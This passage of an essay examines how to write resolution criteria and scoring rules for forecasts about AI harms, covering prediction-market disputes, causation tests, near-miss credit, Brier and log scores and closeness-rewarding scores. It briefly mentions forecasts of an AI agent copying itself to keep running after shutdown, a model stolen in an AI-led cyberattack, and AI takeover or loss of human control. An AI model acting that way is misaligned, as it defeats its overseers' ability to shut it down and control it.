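Gemini's approach of asking whether things will stay as they are is the neatest, because it covers every route by which they might change, including those nobody thought of. The AI equivalent would be to ask whether every state will certify its 2028 presidential election on time, instead of whether deepfakes will disrupt it. However, if the answer were no, we still wouldn't know whether AI had anything to do with the delay.

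Kalshi's rule can also turn the price into a forecast of whether Khamenei will leave office before the deadline, assuming he doesn't die in office first. Let *a* be the chance that he leaves office alive before the deadline, *d* the chance that he dies in office first, and *p* the price. If traders understand the rule and expect the price to hold steady until any death, a contract is worth *a* + *dp*, so *p* = *a*/(1 − *d*). With *a* at 1% and *d* at 50%, the price is 2 cents, even though there is a 51% chance that he will be out of office by the deadline.

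Polymarket's contract, which lacked the exception, stood at 1% the night before the strikes, according to *The Chaos Of Khamenei Prediction Markets*. Traders there gave Khamenei little chance of leaving by any route, so the exception probably wasn't why Kalshi's price was so low. But the same rule could badly distort an AI forecast. Suppose a question asks whether AI will cause 10,000 deaths by 2035, but settles at the crowd's last forecast if criminals misused the system. Forecasters who think criminals are the main danger could honestly answer 2%, and anyone who read only the title would take them for optimists. If criminals then used AI to kill 10,000 people, the question would still settle at the crowd's last forecast, and someone who had said 2% along with everyone else would get an excellent score.

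Kalshi had a legal reason for its exception. Mansour said that US-regulated exchanges may not list markets that settle directly on a death. In June 2026 the CFTC proposed a test that resembles the distinction between outcomes and routes. Lofchie's *CFTC Proposes Public Interest Standard for Prediction-Market Event Contracts* explains that a contract would "involve" war or assassination if its settlement depended on an occurrence within that activity. According to a passage of the proposal quoted in Washington Examiner's *War, high school football, and refs*, a contract that settles on a measurement of commercial shipping would not be a war contract, although a war may stop the ships. Newsroom America's *CFTC Approves Final Rule on Event Contracts Involving Enumerated Activities* (2026) reported that the commission approved a final rule on December 4 and announced it without details. If the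 test survived, people who want US exchanges to list questions about AI-assisted attacks may have to define those questions by outcome.

### When a question names AI as the cause

Questions about AI catastrophe usually combine an outcome with a cause. For example, the user lbiii (2024) asked on the forecasting site Metaculus, *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000 individuals?* One saved copy of the page shows a forecast of 2%. The population threshold is clear enough, but it is harder to decide what counts as AI causing the fall.

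Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series* (2018) includes a question on whether a global catastrophe, if one occurs, will be "due to an artificial intelligence failure-mode." A saved copy of the question shows a forecast of 30%, with a range of 10% to 66.6%. Some of that spread may reflect different ideas of what would count as an AI failure. For example, suppose an AI early-warning system mistakes a satellite launch for an attack, and officers who trust it fire nuclear missiles. The software error, the officers' decision and the existence of the missiles would all be necessary for the deaths.

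A judge could ask whether the deaths would have happened without the AI system. This test gives a clear yes to the missile question, but it is harder to apply to a terrorist who took advice from a chatbot and could have found the same advice in a library a month later. A looser test, that AI contributed to the deaths, would count nearly every disaster once hospitals, armies and power companies all depend on AI software. A stricter test, modeled on the "solely" in Kalshi's rules, would exclude almost every case. Asking for the "main" cause falls between these, but it makes the judge rank causes that were each necessary, and careful judges will rank them differently. The first test is probably the best default, provided the criteria state whether to imagine the world without that particular system or without any AI at all.

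Criteria can also exclude the cases that people warn about. A question on the play-money market Manifold, *Before what year will a Rogue Artificial Intelligence cause at least 1 million deaths?*, requires that the AI's operators could not reasonably have predicted its actions, and it excludes incidents where they knew of the risk and ignored it. This is presumably meant to separate rogue AI from recklessness. But suppose a safety researcher describes a failure in detail, the company reads the report and carries on, and a million people die in that way. Those deaths would not count, because the company had received a specific warning.

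A question that sets only an outcome threshold can count events unrelated to the harm the warning described. In January 2025, a new model from the Chinese company DeepSeek helped wipe around $1 trillion off the value of technology shares. A question about whether AI would cause "$1 trillion of damage" could have resolved to yes because investors thought AI had become cheaper.

Slow harms are even harder to write criteria for. The Ragnarök series counts a catastrophe when at least a tenth of humanity dies within five years, which fits a war or a plague but not a gradual loss of human control in which nobody dies. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict such risks, ran into this problem when it tried to define existential catastrophe. One of its researchers, writing as Jhrosenberg in *All of Jhrosenberg's Comments + Replies*, says the team wanted to stay close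 to the philosopher Toby Ord's definition but "struggled to get satisfying resolution criteria" for an unrecoverable dystopia and especially for the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. In the same exchange, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt suggested defining an AI takeover partly by whether people had intended the AIs in control to be their successors. This raises the same problem of intent as the Venezuela contract, and the people whose intentions mattered might no longer be able to say what they had intended.

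Sexual deepfakes are a more ordinary example of a slow harm. They reach their victims one at a time, so a question about "an incident that harms 100,000 people" would not count them. A question about how many adults report such abuse in a survey like RMIT's, repeated every year with the same wording, would measure the harm and avoid any argument about when it began.

Sometimes nobody can establish who caused the harm. A question about a state using AI in a cyberattack requires proof of both the attacker and the tools, which the attacker may work hard to conceal. If the criteria treat missing proof as a no, forecasters who correctly predicted the attack lose points because the attacker hid the evidence. If the criteria accept a government's public accusation as proof, the answer depends partly on diplomacy, since governments sometimes withhold what they know. Evidence may also arrive late,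 so a question should have one deadline for the attack and another, perhaps two years later, for the proof.

A fractional settlement is more useful here than it was at Kalshi. Judges who think there is a 70% chance that a state was responsible could settle the question at 0.7. That figure would reflect their doubt about the facts, whereas Kalshi's 2 cents reflected what traders had thought before the event. It would still be partial credit, which would affect what forecasters have reason to report.

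### Strict rules and human judges

The argument for strict rules is that everyone knows in advance how a question will be settled. *‘Khamenei Out’ Market Becomes Legal Headache for Kalshi* (Chepkova, 2026) reports that Mansour made this argument after the Khamenei dispute, saying that traders expect an exchange to follow its rules and that changing the settlement afterwards would undermine their trust. The argument is good, but Kalshi's own case supports it poorly. The company had written its exception in advance and still needed two clarifications to decide which price was the last one "prior to the death." The exception also let the exchange set the price aside "at its sole discretion," so the outcome could still depend on the exchange's judgment.

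Judges can rule on what a question was meant to ask when its wording fails to capture that. A panel might have considered what most people who bet on an invasion of Venezuela had in mind, and might have paid them. But judges can be swayed, most obviously by money. Breen writes that when traders dispute a result on Polymarket, holders of a digital token vote on it. The vote is less fair if those holders have a stake in the result. Reputation may be a bigger problem with AI warnings, because the experts best qualified to decide whether AI caused a disaster have often said publicly whether they expected one. Judges would also face strong pressure after a frightening event to find that the warnings had come true.

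Naming the judges beforehand keeps people from picking them once everyone knows what answer they would give. The question should also state how the judges vote and when one must stand aside. This works well for a question that closes in 2028, but for one that closes in 2100, the writer can only name an institution, which may not last that long.

Worked borderline examples take less effort and probably help more. After the Maduro raid, traders could bet on Polymarket's *US forces enter Venezuela again by...?*, which depends on whether American military personnel physically enter the country. Under its rules, special operations forces count, but intelligence operatives don't, and neither does entering Venezuela's waters or airspace. A judge can apply these rules without guessing anyone's intentions. But the examples look very much like responses to the last surprise, and the next one may not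 resemble any of them. The examples for an AI question should at least include a criminal using a freely available model, an accident with no attacker, and a harm in which AI saved the attacker time but wasn't essential.

Using separate questions for the letter and the spirit of a prediction handles surprises better. The first question could be whether the US government will publicly blame a foreign state for an AI-run cyberattack that causes $1 billion of damage by the end of 2028. The second could be whether three named judges, meeting two years later, will conclude that such an attack took place. A forecaster who answers 10% to the first and 25% to the second shows how much they expect the official criteria to miss. If the questions resolve differently, the grader can report both results instead of arguing about which was the real prediction. However, two questions take twice the work,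 and the judges on the second are as open to influence as any others.

Voiding a question seems like the modest option because nobody wins or loses, but it can't always be done. *The Chaos Of Khamenei Prediction Markets* suggests voiding markets on people who die, but says this is probably impractical on an exchange, where some traders will already have sold at a profit. On a site without money it is easy, and sometimes there is no alternative, as when a question about AI persuasion depended on a risk category that OpenAI then dropped.

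Voiding a question because the harm came by an unexpected route is much harder to defend. Suppose a forecaster gives each of ten harms a 30% chance. Three happen by the routes in the criteria, two happen by other routes, and five never happen. If the judge resolves the two unexpected cases as no, three out of ten count as having happened, and the forecaster looks perfectly calibrated. If the judge resolves them as yes, the count is five out of ten, and the forecaster's probabilities were far too low. If the judge voids them, the count is three out of eight, or about 38%, so the forecaster's error looks small and the record no longer shows that anything unexpected happened. Question writers should therefore list the grounds for voiding in advance, such as a data source shutting down, and leave unexpected routes off the list.

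## Scoring rules and the trouble with partial credit afterwards

Once a judge has answered a yes-or-no question, a grader can score the forecasts. The two best-known scoring rules are the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier published in 1950, and the log score, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1952. A lower score is better under both rules.

Let *p* be the probability a forecaster gives to an event, and let *y* be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Then:

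Brier score = (*p* − *y*)²

Log score = −ln(probability given to what happened)

Someone who gives an event a 40% chance has a Brier score of (0.4 − 1)² = 0.36 if it happens and 0.4² = 0.16 if it doesn't. Their log score is −ln 0.4, or about 0.92, if it happens, and −ln 0.6, or about 0.51, if it doesn't. Someone who gives every event a 50% chance always gets a Brier score of 0.25 and a log score of about 0.69.

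Brier and log scores differ most for very confident forecasts. A Brier score can't exceed 1, but a log score has no upper limit, and anyone who gives zero probability to something that happens gets an infinite penalty. If two out of a hundred possible disasters occur, a forecaster who gave each of the hundred a 0.01% chance has a better average Brier score than one who gave each a 10% chance (0.020 against 0.026), but a worse average log score (0.18 against 0.15).

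Neither forecaster was very good, and Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, warn that sound scoring rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently no matter how much data there is. They advise choosing a rule to suit the application. Du (2020), in *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, argues that evaluators should always include the log score. The log score is probably the better choice for AI catastrophes, where dismissing a real danger is the worse mistake, but it can let one bad miss outweigh years of good forecasts.

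### Why honest forecasters expect the best score

A scoring rule is proper if forecasters expect their best score when they report what they believe. It is strictly proper if any other report has a worse expected score. To see that the Brier score is strictly proper, suppose a forecaster believes an event has probability *q* but reports *p*. The expected score is:

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

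A forecaster who believes an event has probability *q* and reports *p* expects a Brier score of *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)², where lower is better. The report affects only the second term, which is zero when *p* = *q* and positive otherwise. Someone who believes 40% therefore expects a score of 0.24 by reporting 40% and 0.33 by reporting 70%. The Brier score is strictly proper, meaning that forecasters expect their best score only when they report what they believe. The log score is strictly proper too.

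Many natural ways of grading are not proper. Du cites John Finley's tornado forecasts of 1884, which Finley graded by the percentage that were correct. Because tornadoes are rare, he would have scored higher by never forecasting one.

The derivation also assumes that the judge's answer doesn't depend on the number the forecaster gave. Graders who give credit for near misses after the event can easily break that assumption.

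### When exaggeration pays

Suppose a forecaster warns that a state will use AI to black out a city. She thinks there is a 0.4 chance of this, a 0.3 chance that AI will cause a blackout by another route, such as a criminal gang, and a 0.3 chance that AI will cause no blackout. If only the predicted route counts, she gets her best expected Brier score, 0.24, by reporting 0.4.

Suppose a gang causes the blackout, and the graders decide to be generous. They count it as a yes for anyone who gave the warning more than 50%, since those people were clearly sounding the alarm, and as a no for everyone else. A forecaster who expects this treatment should exaggerate. If she reports 0.7, she gets a yes whenever a blackout happens by either route, so her expected score is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. Lower is better, and an honest report has an expected score of 0.24. Any report from about 53% to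 87% has a better expected score than the honest one. The log score has the same problem, with an expected score of 0.61 for exaggerating and 0.67 for honesty.

This rule can affect forecasts without being announced if forecasters notice how graders treated the last near miss. People seem to apply this leniency selectively. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected experts' political and economic forecasts for almost 20 years, and Collins, in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, recounts how the experts explained their failures. They commonly said that a forecast had nearly come true and shouldn't be held against them, but almost none made that excuse for other people. Some also said they had made "the right mistake" by erring on the side of safety. Tetlock adjusted the scores to allow for these defenses, but experts who relied on one big idea still did worse than those who drew on many.

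Graders can avoid rewarding exaggeration by announcing beforehand that they will record every near miss as 0.5, whatever probability the forecaster gave. This rule is proper, meaning that a forecaster does best by reporting the grade she expects on average. For the forecaster in the example, that is 0.4 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.55. But 0.55 isn't her probability of an attack by a state, or of a blackout by any route. Someone who gave the state a 10% chance and other culprits 90% would also report 0.55, and a power company deciding whether to prepare for a hostile state would want to tell the two forecasts apart.

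The table shows how the best report changes with the treatment of near misses, though the forecaster's beliefs stay the same.

| How the judge records a near miss | Best report | What the number means |
|---|---|---|
| No | 0.40 | Chance of the predicted route |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | Expected grade |
| Void | 0.57 | Chance of the predicted route, assuming no near miss |
| Yes, for everyone | 0.70 | Chance of the harm by any route |
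| Yes, only for reports above 0.5 | 0.70 | Chance of the predicted route or of any route, whichever pays better |

Any of the first four rules is usable if everyone knows in advance which one applies, but scores under different rules shouldn't be compared. Half credit lowers this forecaster's expected Brier score from 0.24 to 0.17, although she knows no more about blackouts than before. Some proper scores reward closeness, but they need a probability for each route.

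### Sixty-nine forecasts without probabilities

Some graders already give half credit. The annual State of AI Report (2026) ends each edition with about ten predictions for the next twelve months and grades them in the following edition. It has graded 69 predictions made from 2018 to 2025, with 33 hits, 13 partials and 23 misses. The success rate is 48% counting only full hits, or 57% with half credit for partials. A partial is a prediction that was "directionally right but failed a specific condition," such as one that got the trend right but named the wrong actor.

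Publishing both percentages was good practice. If partials counted in full, the figure would be 67%. The scoring of partials matters even more for the ten predictions made in 2025, which had two hits, five partials and three misses. Their success rate is 20%, 45% or 70%, depending on whether a partial gets no credit, half credit or full credit.

One of those partly correct predictions closely resembles the problem with AI warnings. The State of AI Report had predicted that a cyberattack using deepfakes or AI agents would trigger the first emergency debate on AI security at NATO or the UN. Its *AI predictions for 2027* (2026), which lists every verdict, reports that AI risks did reach the UN Security Council but could not establish that an attack had prompted an emergency debate. The prediction earned half credit even though its main claim was about what an attack would cause.

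Other verdicts don't fit the stated definition of a partial. The authors predicted that Apple's research would speed up the trend toward AI that runs on personal devices. They call this their cleanest example of the right trend and the wrong protagonist, yet graded it a miss. They gave a full hit to a prediction that a smaller model would match the best accuracy on an image-recognition test, although the model they cited scored 89.53% and the best score was 90.88%. They also wrote "Not yet, but there's still time" to explain giving half credit to a prediction that a media company would be investigated over the 2024 US election.

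These inconsistencies have little effect on the total. Moving one verdict by half a point changes the 57% by 0.7 percentage points, and some of the mistaken verdicts were too harsh while others were too generous. The paper also gives a reason for each verdict, which lets readers find the inconsistencies, and includes a warning to treat partials "with appropriate suspicion."

The larger problem is that the predictions had no probabilities. A 48% hit rate would be impressive if the forecasters thought each prediction had a 30% chance, and poor if they thought each had an 80% chance. Counting partials as misses, the average Brier score would be 0.28 if they had said 30% every time, 0.25 if they had said 50%, and 0.35 if they had said 80%. We can't tell from the tally which of these is closest to what they believed, so we can't tell whether they were overconfident. The tally also gives equal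 weight to predictions of very different difficulty. For example, one said that Nvidia's challengers would fail to weaken its position, and another that a drug discovered with machine learning would succeed in trials within a year.

A hit rate also rewards caution. The paper acknowledges that predicting nothing unusual "would score well and say nothing." It argues that a coin flip is the wrong comparison because most of its predictions were for unlikely events. That may well be true, but a probability next to each prediction would have shown how unlikely the forecasters thought the events were.

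The tally shows how often a group of people who made specific, dated predictions were right, and it gives some idea of where they went wrong. With half credit allowed, the predictions from 2018 to 2024 about industry scored 75%, while those about geopolitics and investment each scored 38%. This difference is only a hint, because there were ten predictions about industry and four about each of the other subjects. The written reasons are probably more informative than the percentages. Many of the misses were early, such as the 2018 prediction that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip companies would become an explicit part of the US-China trade war.

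Two of the nine predictions for 2027 are that a leading AI lab's model will be stolen in an AI-led cyberattack, and that a deployed AI agent will copy itself and keep running after the original is shut down. Their authors could still add probabilities to these predictions, and a grader could then score them properly in a year.

### Warnings that say "could" or "may"

The State of AI Report predicts outright that things will happen, but many AI warnings say only that they "could" or "may." A grader who wants to score those warnings has to decide whether to assign them probabilities.

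The CIA's Sherman Kent described the danger in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964). In 1951 he and his colleagues wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility." Kent meant a probability of about 65%. A State Department official told Kent that he and his staff had taken the phrase to mean something much lower, so Kent asked the colleagues who had approved the wording what they had meant. Their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

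Kent concluded that analysts should use "possible" without a modifier, and only for important events whose chances they couldn't estimate. He listed "could," "may" and "might" as synonyms. If a warning uses these words in Kent's sense, its author has declined to give a probability, and a grader who supplies one is inventing it.

Most people don't follow Kent's rule, and researchers have measured how readers interpret these words. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) combines several studies and reports about 50% for "may" and 47% for "could be." Using these numbers in the Brier score could misstate the speaker's forecast, because readers' interpretations can be very different from what the speaker means.

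*Can > Will* (Teigen and Filkuková, 2013) reports experiments in which people saw that laptop batteries lasted between 1.5 and 3.5 hours. They typically wrote that a battery "can" last 3.5 hours, the unlikely maximum. *People prefer to predict middle, most likely quantitative outcomes (not extreme ones)* (Juanchich, Sirota and Teigen, 2023) describes an earlier study in which people chose a sea-level rise with a 10% chance as one that was "possible." The same people then estimated that the rise they had chosen had a 50% chance.

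Many people who warn about AI catastrophes probably use "could" for the worst outcome they take seriously. Suppose a researcher writes that AI could black out a city and privately gives it a 5% chance, but a grader scores "could" as 47%. If there is no blackout, the researcher's Brier score is 0.22 instead of 0.0025, and the warning looks seriously exaggerated. If there is a blackout, the score is 0.28 instead of 0.90, and the researcher looks far more prescient than they were.

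Asking a language model for the number doesn't solve this. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) compared how various models interpret probability words and found that their interpretations, like people's, varied most for "possible."

*Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts* (Lehner, Michelson and colleagues, 2012) describes a more careful method. The researchers took 237 predictions from 14 intelligence and political-risk documents and asked several readers to estimate, from the whole document, what probability its authors had in mind for each one. Other people, who had not seen the documents, judged whether each event had happened. The averaged probabilities were fairly well calibrated, with a typical gap of 11 percentage points between these probabilities and how often events occurred. There was no sign that readers who already knew the outcomes had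 made the forecasts look better.

Graders of AI warnings should copy the separation of roles, because someone who doesn't know what a warning said can't stretch the facts to fit it. But the method is less suited to "could," since most of the inferred probabilities lay between 70% and 90%, which means the documents mainly used stronger language. The researchers also left out conditional predictions, which would exclude Rubio's remark about a fake the night before a vote. They considered error scores largely uninformative for such documents, because authors choose to write about uncertain events and leave out the easy ones. Their method can show whether a large collection of warnings was calibrated as readers understood it, but it is little help in judging a single person's "could."

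A grader can report a range of scores for a word like "probably," which ODNI officially defines as 55–80%. The Brier score is between 0.04 and 0.20 if the event happened, and between 0.30 and 0.64 if it didn't. A similar range for "could" would be nearly useless. If "could" means anything from 5% to 50%, the score is between 0.25 and 0.90 if the event happened, and between almost zero and 0.25 if it didn't.

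It is better to leave "could" and "may" warnings unscored and record only that they named the danger. That deserves a little credit, especially if few others had noticed the danger, but not much, because naming dangers takes little effort, and Kent worried that readers would stop paying attention if analysts listed too many possibilities.

A grader can ask a warning's author for a probability, but only while the outcome is still unknown, because memory is unreliable afterwards. Many of Tetlock's experts remembered giving higher probabilities to events that happened than they had. Authors may object that a number would be falsely precise. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) tested this objection in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*. They rounded the probabilities in 888,328 geopolitical forecasts into the broad categories that words convey, and the forecasts became less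 accurate.

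## Giving credit for near misses without rewarding exaggeration

Weather forecasters call the problem of scoring near misses the double penalty. If a computer model forecasts heavy rain over one town and the rain falls on the next town instead, a grader who checks each place separately counts two errors, a false alarm in the first town and a miss in the second. A model that forecast no rain anywhere would be charged only with the miss. In *Verifying high-resolution forecasts*, Haiden and Lledó (2023) point out that the misplaced forecast gets twice the error of the no-rain forecast, although it is more useful, as with the misplaced thunderstorms described earlier. The problem was growing at the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, where they work, as the centre moved to more detailed maps.

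AI warnings have the same problem. Someone who names a particular culprit and method can be wrong in more ways than someone who expects nothing to happen.

### Credit for rain nearby

One widely used remedy is the Fractions Skill Score, which compares neighborhoods instead of single points. The grader divides the map into squares and marks each one where rainfall exceeds some threshold, once for the forecast and once for the observations. The grader then draws a neighborhood around every square and finds the fraction of marked squares inside it. If *f* is the forecast fraction and *o* the observed one, the score, as Antonio and Aitchison (2023), in *How to derive skill from the Fractions Skill Score*, set it out, is:

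FSS = 1 − Σ(*f* − *o*)² / (Σ*f*² + Σ*o*²)

The sums run over all the neighborhoods. A score of 1 is a perfect match and 0 is the worst possible result, so higher is better, unlike in the previous section.

In a simple example, rain is forecast in the fourth square of a row and observed in the fifth. If each neighborhood is one square wide, the forecast scores 0. At three squares wide it scores 0.67, and at five it scores 0.80. A forecast of no rain scores 0 at every size, so the near miss beats it at the two wider sizes. But wider neighborhoods also raise the expected score of a random forecast that has rain in the right number of squares overall. Antonio and Aitchison worked out that score and recommend judging forecasts against it.

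A worse fault, for anyone borrowing the score for risk warnings, is that it often rewards forecasting too much rain. Antonio (2026), in *Investigating How the Fractions Skill Score and Brier Divergence Skill Score Reflect*, derived the amount of rain that gets the best score when everything else about the forecast stays the same. If the forecast and observed fractions have a correlation of 0.5, and the standard deviation of each equals the average observed fraction, Antonio's formula gives the best score to a forecast with about 30% too much rain. That excess raises the score from 0.75 to 0.77. If the correlation is zero, the best excess is 73%, which raises the score from 0.50 to 0.58. This happens because the forecast also appears in the denominator, so extra rain makes the errors look smaller by comparison. The effect disappears when the forecast matches the observations closely or the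 neighborhoods are very large.

Antonio's solution is to use percentiles. Marking the wettest 5% of squares on each map, for example, gives the forecast and the observations the same number of marks. The equivalent for AI would be to have every forecaster name the same number of harms. That would stop people from gaining by warning about everything, but it would also discard how worried each forecaster was, which is most of what a risk forecast is meant to convey. Antonio also notes that percentiles may be unusable for events that simply happen or don't, and most AI warnings are about such events.

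### Ana, Ben and the extra question

The Fractions Skill Score usefully grades a forecast at more than one level of detail. Forecasters who give probabilities can get the same benefit by answering an extra question, without the incentive to exaggerate.

Suppose Ana and Ben are forecasting the AI blackout from the previous section. The predicted route is an attack by a state, and the other route is anything else, such as an attack by a criminal gang. Ana gives the predicted route a probability of 0.6, the other route 0.1 and no blackout 0.3. Ben gives them 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8. A gang then causes a blackout. The table shows their Brier scores, where lower is better.

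| Question | Answer | Ana's forecast | Ana's score | Ben's forecast | Ben's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackout by the predicted route? | No | 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Blackout by the other route? | Yes | 0.1 | 0.81 | 0.1 | 0.81 |
| **Total for the two routes** | | | **1.17** | | **0.82** |
| Blackout by any route? | Yes | 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.2 | 0.64 |
| **Total for all three** | | | **1.26** | | **1.46** |

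Ben scores better than Ana on the two route questions, even though he thought a blackout was unlikely. This is the double penalty again, since Ana loses points on both the attack that didn't happen and the one that did. Adding a question about the harm class puts Ana ahead.

The extra question doesn't give Ana a reason to exaggerate. The Brier score is proper, so she gets her best expected score on each question by reporting her honest probability. She can do this on all three questions at once, because her honest probability for the class is the sum of her probabilities for the routes. Honest reporting therefore also gives her the best expected total. This remains true if the grader multiplies each question's score by a fixed weight, as long as no weight is negative, since a negative weight would reward inaccurate forecasts.

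She also pays for her warning if nothing happens. With no blackout, her total for the three questions would be 0.86 and Ben's 0.06.

The third question doesn't reward Ana for being close when it has the same weight as each route question. Suppose a third forecaster, Cara, swaps two of Ana's numbers and gives the predicted route 0.3, the other route 0.1 and no blackout 0.6. Cara was further from the truth, because she put most of her probability on no blackout, but her total is also 1.26. Ana beats Ben only because he put 0.8 on a single wrong answer, whereas she divided her 0.9 between two. To reward closeness, the grader has to give the third question more weight than each route question. If it counts double, the totals are 1.35 for Ana, 1.62 for Cara and 2.10 for Ben.

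### Splitting the log score

The log score treats Ana and Ben alike. Both gave 0.1 to what happened, so each scores 2.303. But the probability of the other route is the probability of a blackout multiplied by the probability of that route if there is a blackout. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so the score splits exactly into two parts:

−ln P(route) = −ln P(class) − ln P(route given class)

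| Part of the log score | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Class: was there a blackout? | 0.357 | 1.609 |
| Route, given a blackout | 1.946 | 0.693 |
| Total | 2.303 | 2.303 |

Ana scored well on the blackout, which she thought likely, but badly on the route, because she gave the gang's route only one chance in seven if a blackout happened. Ben did not expect the blackout, but he thought the two routes equally likely, so his 0.693 on the route reflects no opinion about which was more likely. Ana would have scored better on the route if she had also given the two equal odds.

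The split is probably more useful than any total. A city deciding whether to buy generators would have done better to listen to Ana, but her forecast would have misled an investigator deciding whom to watch. A grader who still wants a single number can weight the two parts differently, and the score remains proper. If the class part counts double, Ana scores 2.66 and Ben 3.91. If no blackout occurs, there is no route to score, and the class part alone gives 1.204 for Ana and 0.223 for Ben.

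### Can a proper score value closeness?

Philosophers have debated a more general form of this problem. In *What Accuracy Could Not Be*, Oddie argues that a proper scoring rule can't adequately reward closeness to the truth. His example is a forecast of whether tomorrow will be hot and whether it will be rainy. If it turns out hot and rainy, "hot and dry" and "cold and rainy" each get one thing wrong, while "cold and dry" gets both wrong.

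Oddie shows that covering more questions won't make a score reflect this if they all count equally. The four possible outcomes can be combined into 15 statements, such as "hot," "hot or dry" and "hot if and only if rainy." Someone certain of "hot and dry" is wrong about eight of them, and so is someone certain of "cold and dry." Some statements therefore have to count for more than others.

Oddie then proposes a principle he calls Proximity. Roughly, if a forecaster has spread probability over several outcomes, moving all of it to the one closest to the truth shouldn't make the forecast less accurate. Suppose the weather turns out hot and rainy. One forecaster was certain of "hot and dry," and another gave 50% to that and 50% to "cold and rainy." Both outcomes are one mistake from the truth, so by Proximity the certain forecaster can't be the less accurate of the two. But if the grader scores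 "hot" and "rainy" separately with equal weight, the certain forecaster's Brier scores are 0 and 1, for a total of 1, while the hedger scores 0.25 on each, for a total of 0.5. Lower Brier scores are better, so this way of grading violates Proximity.

Changing the weights doesn't remove the conflict. Under the proper scores Oddie considers, a 50% forecast is always penalized less than half as much as being certain and wrong, so hedging between two wrong answers earns a smaller penalty than choosing one. The only way to avoid a conflict in this comparison is to put all the weight on the proposition "it is hot if and only if it is rainy", and that fails when the hedger divides the probability between "hot and dry" and "cold and dry" instead. Oddie also proves that the conflict remains if the weights depend on which outcome is true, although he leaves open whether a score that doesn't simply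 add up errors could avoid it.

The proof seems sound, so the dispute is about Proximity. Dunn (2018), in *Accuracy, Verisimilitude, and Scoring Rules*, rejects Proximity because a forecaster who moves everything onto one false outcome has overcommitted to it, even if it is the closest one to the truth. Schoenfield (2022), in *Accuracy and Verisimilitude*, agrees and adds a practical argument. If someone may have to bet on a false claim at unknown odds, their expected loss rises with the square of the probability they give it, so spreading a given amount of probability evenly over false claims is safer than concentrating it.

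This reply is convincing for risk forecasts. If a gang attacks, someone who was certain the attacker would be a state is in a worse position than someone who was unsure, and a score should reflect that.

Schoenfield proposes instead that the closer forecast should score better when other things are equal. In the simplest case, two forecasts contain the same probabilities, but one assigns the larger probability to the nearer outcome, as with Ana and Cara. She proves that a Brier score with well-chosen weights can respect this principle in the kinds of cases Oddie uses. She has to add a condition, because moving probability to a nearer outcome can worsen the score if that outcome shares a mistake with another one the forecaster already favors. She didn't show that a suitable score exists for every set of outcomes.

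McCutcheon proved in *A Note on Verisimilitude and Accuracy* that for any finite set of outcomes, and any distances between them, some strictly proper score rewards closeness in a sense similar to Schoenfield's. Suppose a forecaster gives a nearer false outcome 10% and a further one 50%. If she moves probability from the further to the nearer, her score improves as long as the nearer one ends up with no more than 50%. Beyond that, the theorem doesn't guarantee an improvement. It avoids Oddie's objection because it doesn't guarantee credit for putting all the probability on the nearest false outcome.

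The grader takes each pair of outcomes in turn, treats the two as one, and calculates the log score. She then multiplies each score by a weight that is larger when the two outcomes are closer, such as 1/(1 + distance), and adds up the results. A forecaster who confuses two similar outcomes loses nothing when those two are merged, and the score for that merger has the most weight. Each log score is proper and no weight is negative, so the total is proper for the same reason as before.

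For the blackout, suppose the two routes are at distance 1 from each other and each is at distance 3 from no blackout.

| Outcomes treated as one | Weight | Ana | Ben | Cara |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted route and other route | 1/2 | 0.357 | 1.609 | 0.916 |
| Other route and no blackout | 1/4 | 0.916 | 0.105 | 0.357 |
| Predicted route and no blackout | 1/4 | 2.303 | 2.303 | 2.303 |
| Weighted total | | 0.98 | 1.41 | 1.12 |

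All three forecasters tie on the ordinary log score, but here Ana comes first and Ben last. The distances 1 and 3 are invented, but Ana would still come first as long as the two routes are closer to each other than to no blackout.

Like the log score, the method gives an infinite penalty to a forecast that ruled out what happened. With three or more outcomes, at least one of the mergers leaves the true outcome on its own, so the penalty applies however close the rest of the forecast was. McCutcheon left open whether a score with a maximum penalty could do the same job for every set of outcomes. Until someone finds one, forecasters should give at least a little probability to routes they haven't thought of.

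### Why not the ranked probability score?

Forecasters already have a well-known proper score that rewards closeness, the ranked probability score. It works when the outcomes have a natural order, such as the number of people killed. The grader puts the outcomes in order and compares cumulative probabilities:

RPS = Σ(*P* − *O*)²

Each boundary between neighboring outcomes contributes one term. *P* is the total probability the forecaster assigned to outcomes below that boundary, and *O* is 1 if the true outcome was below it and 0 if not.

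Suppose an AI accident kills fewer than 100 people, and two forecasters had each given that outcome a 20% chance. The first gave 70% to a toll between 100 and 9,999 and 10% to anything higher. The second gave 10% to the middle range and 70% to anything higher. Both have a Brier score of 1.14, summed over the three outcomes, but the ranked probability score penalizes the second forecaster more, with 1.13 compared with 0.65 for the first. This seems right, because the second expected a much larger disaster.

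Routes have no such order. Suppose the possible culprits are a state, a gang and an AI agent acting without instruction, and a forecaster gives them 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. If the AI agent is responsible, the score is 1.45 with the culprits listed in that order, but 0.82 if the grader lists the gang first and the state second. Even the order "predicted route, other route, no harm" fails, because it puts the other route halfway between the predicted one and no harm. Ana and Cara therefore tie again, at 0.45, when the other route happens.

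Some forecasters object to the ranked probability score even when the outcomes have a natural order. Wheatcroft (2019), in *Evaluating probabilistic forecasts of football matches*, disputes the common view that the score suits football because a home win is closer to a draw than to an away win. In one of his examples, one forecast gives a home win 57%, a draw 33% and an away win 10%, while another gives them 60%, 20% and 20%. If the home team wins, the first forecast gets a slightly better ranked probability score, though it gave a home win a lower probability. Wheatcroft argues that a home win is almost no evidence of how likely a draw was, so the probability given to a draw shouldn't affect the grade.

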